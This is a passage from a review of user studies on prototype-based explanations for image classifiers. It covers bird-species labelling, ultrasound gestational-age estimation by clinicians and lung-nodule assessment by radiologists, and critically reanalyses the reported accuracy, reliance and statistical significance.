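The groups judged different classifiers, which made different mistakes. A cleaner comparison used CHM-Corr's photographs with and without the marks. Participants were right 69.7 per cent of the time with the marks and 65.7 per cent without them, a statistically significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some marks made people doubt the prediction because they fell on the background. So a match in the wrong place can be useful to a person if the display shows where it is.

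On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best, at 81.6 per cent. Before each bird photograph, every participant also saw six photographs of the predicted species, so even the "no explanation" group saw some examples. The study therefore tested the value of adding examples chosen for their similarity to the input.

### Examples from several likely species

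Examples from a single species show what supports the predicted label but not what else the bird could be. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead showed 27 people one photograph from each of the five species that the classifier ranked most likely. Another 33 people saw five photographs of the top species. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two rows and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

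| | Examples of the top species | Examples of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All judgements right in the study | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| All judgements right if 88.6% of labels were correct | 83.2% | 76.3% |

The contrasting examples more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, which is the strongest evidence here that examples can help people find mistakes. But half of the labels in the study were wrong. At the classifier's normal error rate, the contrasting examples would make people less accurate overall, because for every 1,000 photographs people would reject 31 more wrong labels but also 99 more correct ones. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.6 per cent of the time.

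The contrasting examples would therefore be worthwhile if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as doubting a correct label. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rare, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

Outside image classification, prototypes have also helped people anticipate when an agent that drives a simulated racing car would fail. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people saw prototypes of typical driving situations and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes didn't make people more confident overall.

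### Estimating the age of a pregnancy

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of whether part prototypes help experts make better decisions. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy had advanced) from 65 ultrasound images of the foetal head. They worked first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least 24 hours between stages.

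The model was a version of ProtoPNet with 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed its weakest connections and retrained it, so the four prototypes on display accounted for an average of 80 per cent of the model's reasoning instead of 42 per cent. The clinicians therefore saw a much more complete explanation than the few strongest matches of an ordinary ProtoPNet would provide.

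| | Unaided | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' error by a third. The further fall from 15.7 to 14.3 days could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.6). The test behind this *p*-value treats the stages as if each had different participants. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the published individual changes, gives a *p*-value of about 0.35 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. Ten clinicians were too few to rule out either a useful benefit or a small harm.

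Another problem is that the stages came in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the change between the last two. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. Confidence rose significantly at each stage, while trust fell slightly, but not significantly.

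The average also hides large differences between clinicians. With explanations, error fell for six of them, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

On its own, the model was off by only 9.4 days on average, so anything that made clinicians follow it more closely was likely to help, whether or not they understood the reasons for its estimates. This doesn't explain every case, because a third clinician also improved by 7.1 days although their agreement rose only from 29 to 37 per cent.

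Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. Some clinicians complained that the heatmaps and boxes had no visible connection to the test image. One couldn't understand why patches came from very different gestational ages. The model's design allowed this because a prototype could count towards several age ranges.

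Sonographers normally calculate gestational age from measurements such as head circumference, so nobody in the study had training in estimating it by eye. The task also differs from classification, because a clinician can move an estimate part of the way towards the model's but has to either accept or reject a label.

### When following the model is appropriate

Nicolson and colleagues judge whether a clinician relies on a model appropriately by comparing the model's error with the clinician's unaided error, because a numerical estimate is rarely exactly right. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided estimate, or doesn't move towards it when it is no closer.

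For example, suppose the true age is 200 days and a clinician first estimates 220. If the model's estimate is 210, moving to 212 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 220 is under-reliance. If the model's estimate is 225, moving to 223 is over-reliance.

This definition of over-reliance is based on the direction of the change, not the accuracy of the result. Suppose the true value is 200, the clinician first estimates 190, and the model estimates 215. If the clinician then moves to 200, the change counts as over-reliance even though the new estimate is exactly right. Moving toward the less accurate estimate can reduce the error when the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the true value.

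Appropriate reliance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who always moved towards the model, without judging whether it was right, would get a score equal to the share of images on which the model was more accurate. The rise from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent was not significant, and even a significant rise would not by itself show that clinicians had learned to recognise the model's mistakes.

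When the clinicians saw explanations, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. Their main problem was ignoring good advice, whereas participants in the bird studies accepted too many wrong labels. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow a model would therefore help the clinicians but make the bird-study participants' problem worse.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses

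In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) looked separately at correct and wrong predictions. Six radiologists judged how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw its scores for attributes such as roundness and sharpness of the edge. For the last 12, they saw the scores together with a prototype image for each attribute. Half of the predictions in each group were wrong.

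When the model was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they did worst with both, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. Five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the prototypes did.

The results are consistent with prototypes making any prediction more persuasive, but the study was very small. Each combination of explanation and correctness had only six nodules and 36 judgements across all the radiologists. The three kinds of explanation also used different nodules, so some of the differences in the results may reflect how hard the nodules were to judge.

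The study's conditions may have made the radiologists easier to persuade. They saw a single flat image of each nodule instead of the three-dimensional scan they normally use, and had no information about the patient. The model's usual accuracy was 93 per cent, so in practice it would be wrong far less often than in the study. Gallée and colleagues did not test whether, at that accuracy, the benefit on correct predictions would outweigh the harm on wrong ones.

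### No user study of PCX

No user study of PCX appears to exist. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated it with automatic measures and with examples they interpreted themselves. The closest evidence is the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues, but they did not show participants any prototypical strategies.

Researchers could test how well people review the prototypes of a class by planting shortcuts in some classes and counting how many shortcuts the reviewers find and how many sound strategies they reject. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a small exercise of this kind, in which computer science students marked PIP-Net prototypes as spurious in six debugging sessions.

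Researchers could test how well people judge single predictions by comparing people who see only the label and its likelihood with people who also see the nearest prototype and how the image differs from it. The test should include a realistic share of wrong predictions, because the *PCNN* results would lead to opposite recommendations at different error rates.

The choice of prototype might matter as much for PCX as the choice of examples did in the bird study. Showing people a training image from the predicted class could make a wrong label more convincing, though the list of overused and underused concepts might counteract this.

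Dreyer and colleagues note that PCX can also compare a prediction with the prototypes of other classes. In one network, the prototypes for the brambling and the robin were 80 per cent similar. They shared an orange-brown colour, but a spotted grey and white texture indicated a brambling. Pointing out this texture would let people contrast likely species, as the photographs in *PCNN* did, though it might also lead them to reject more correct labels.
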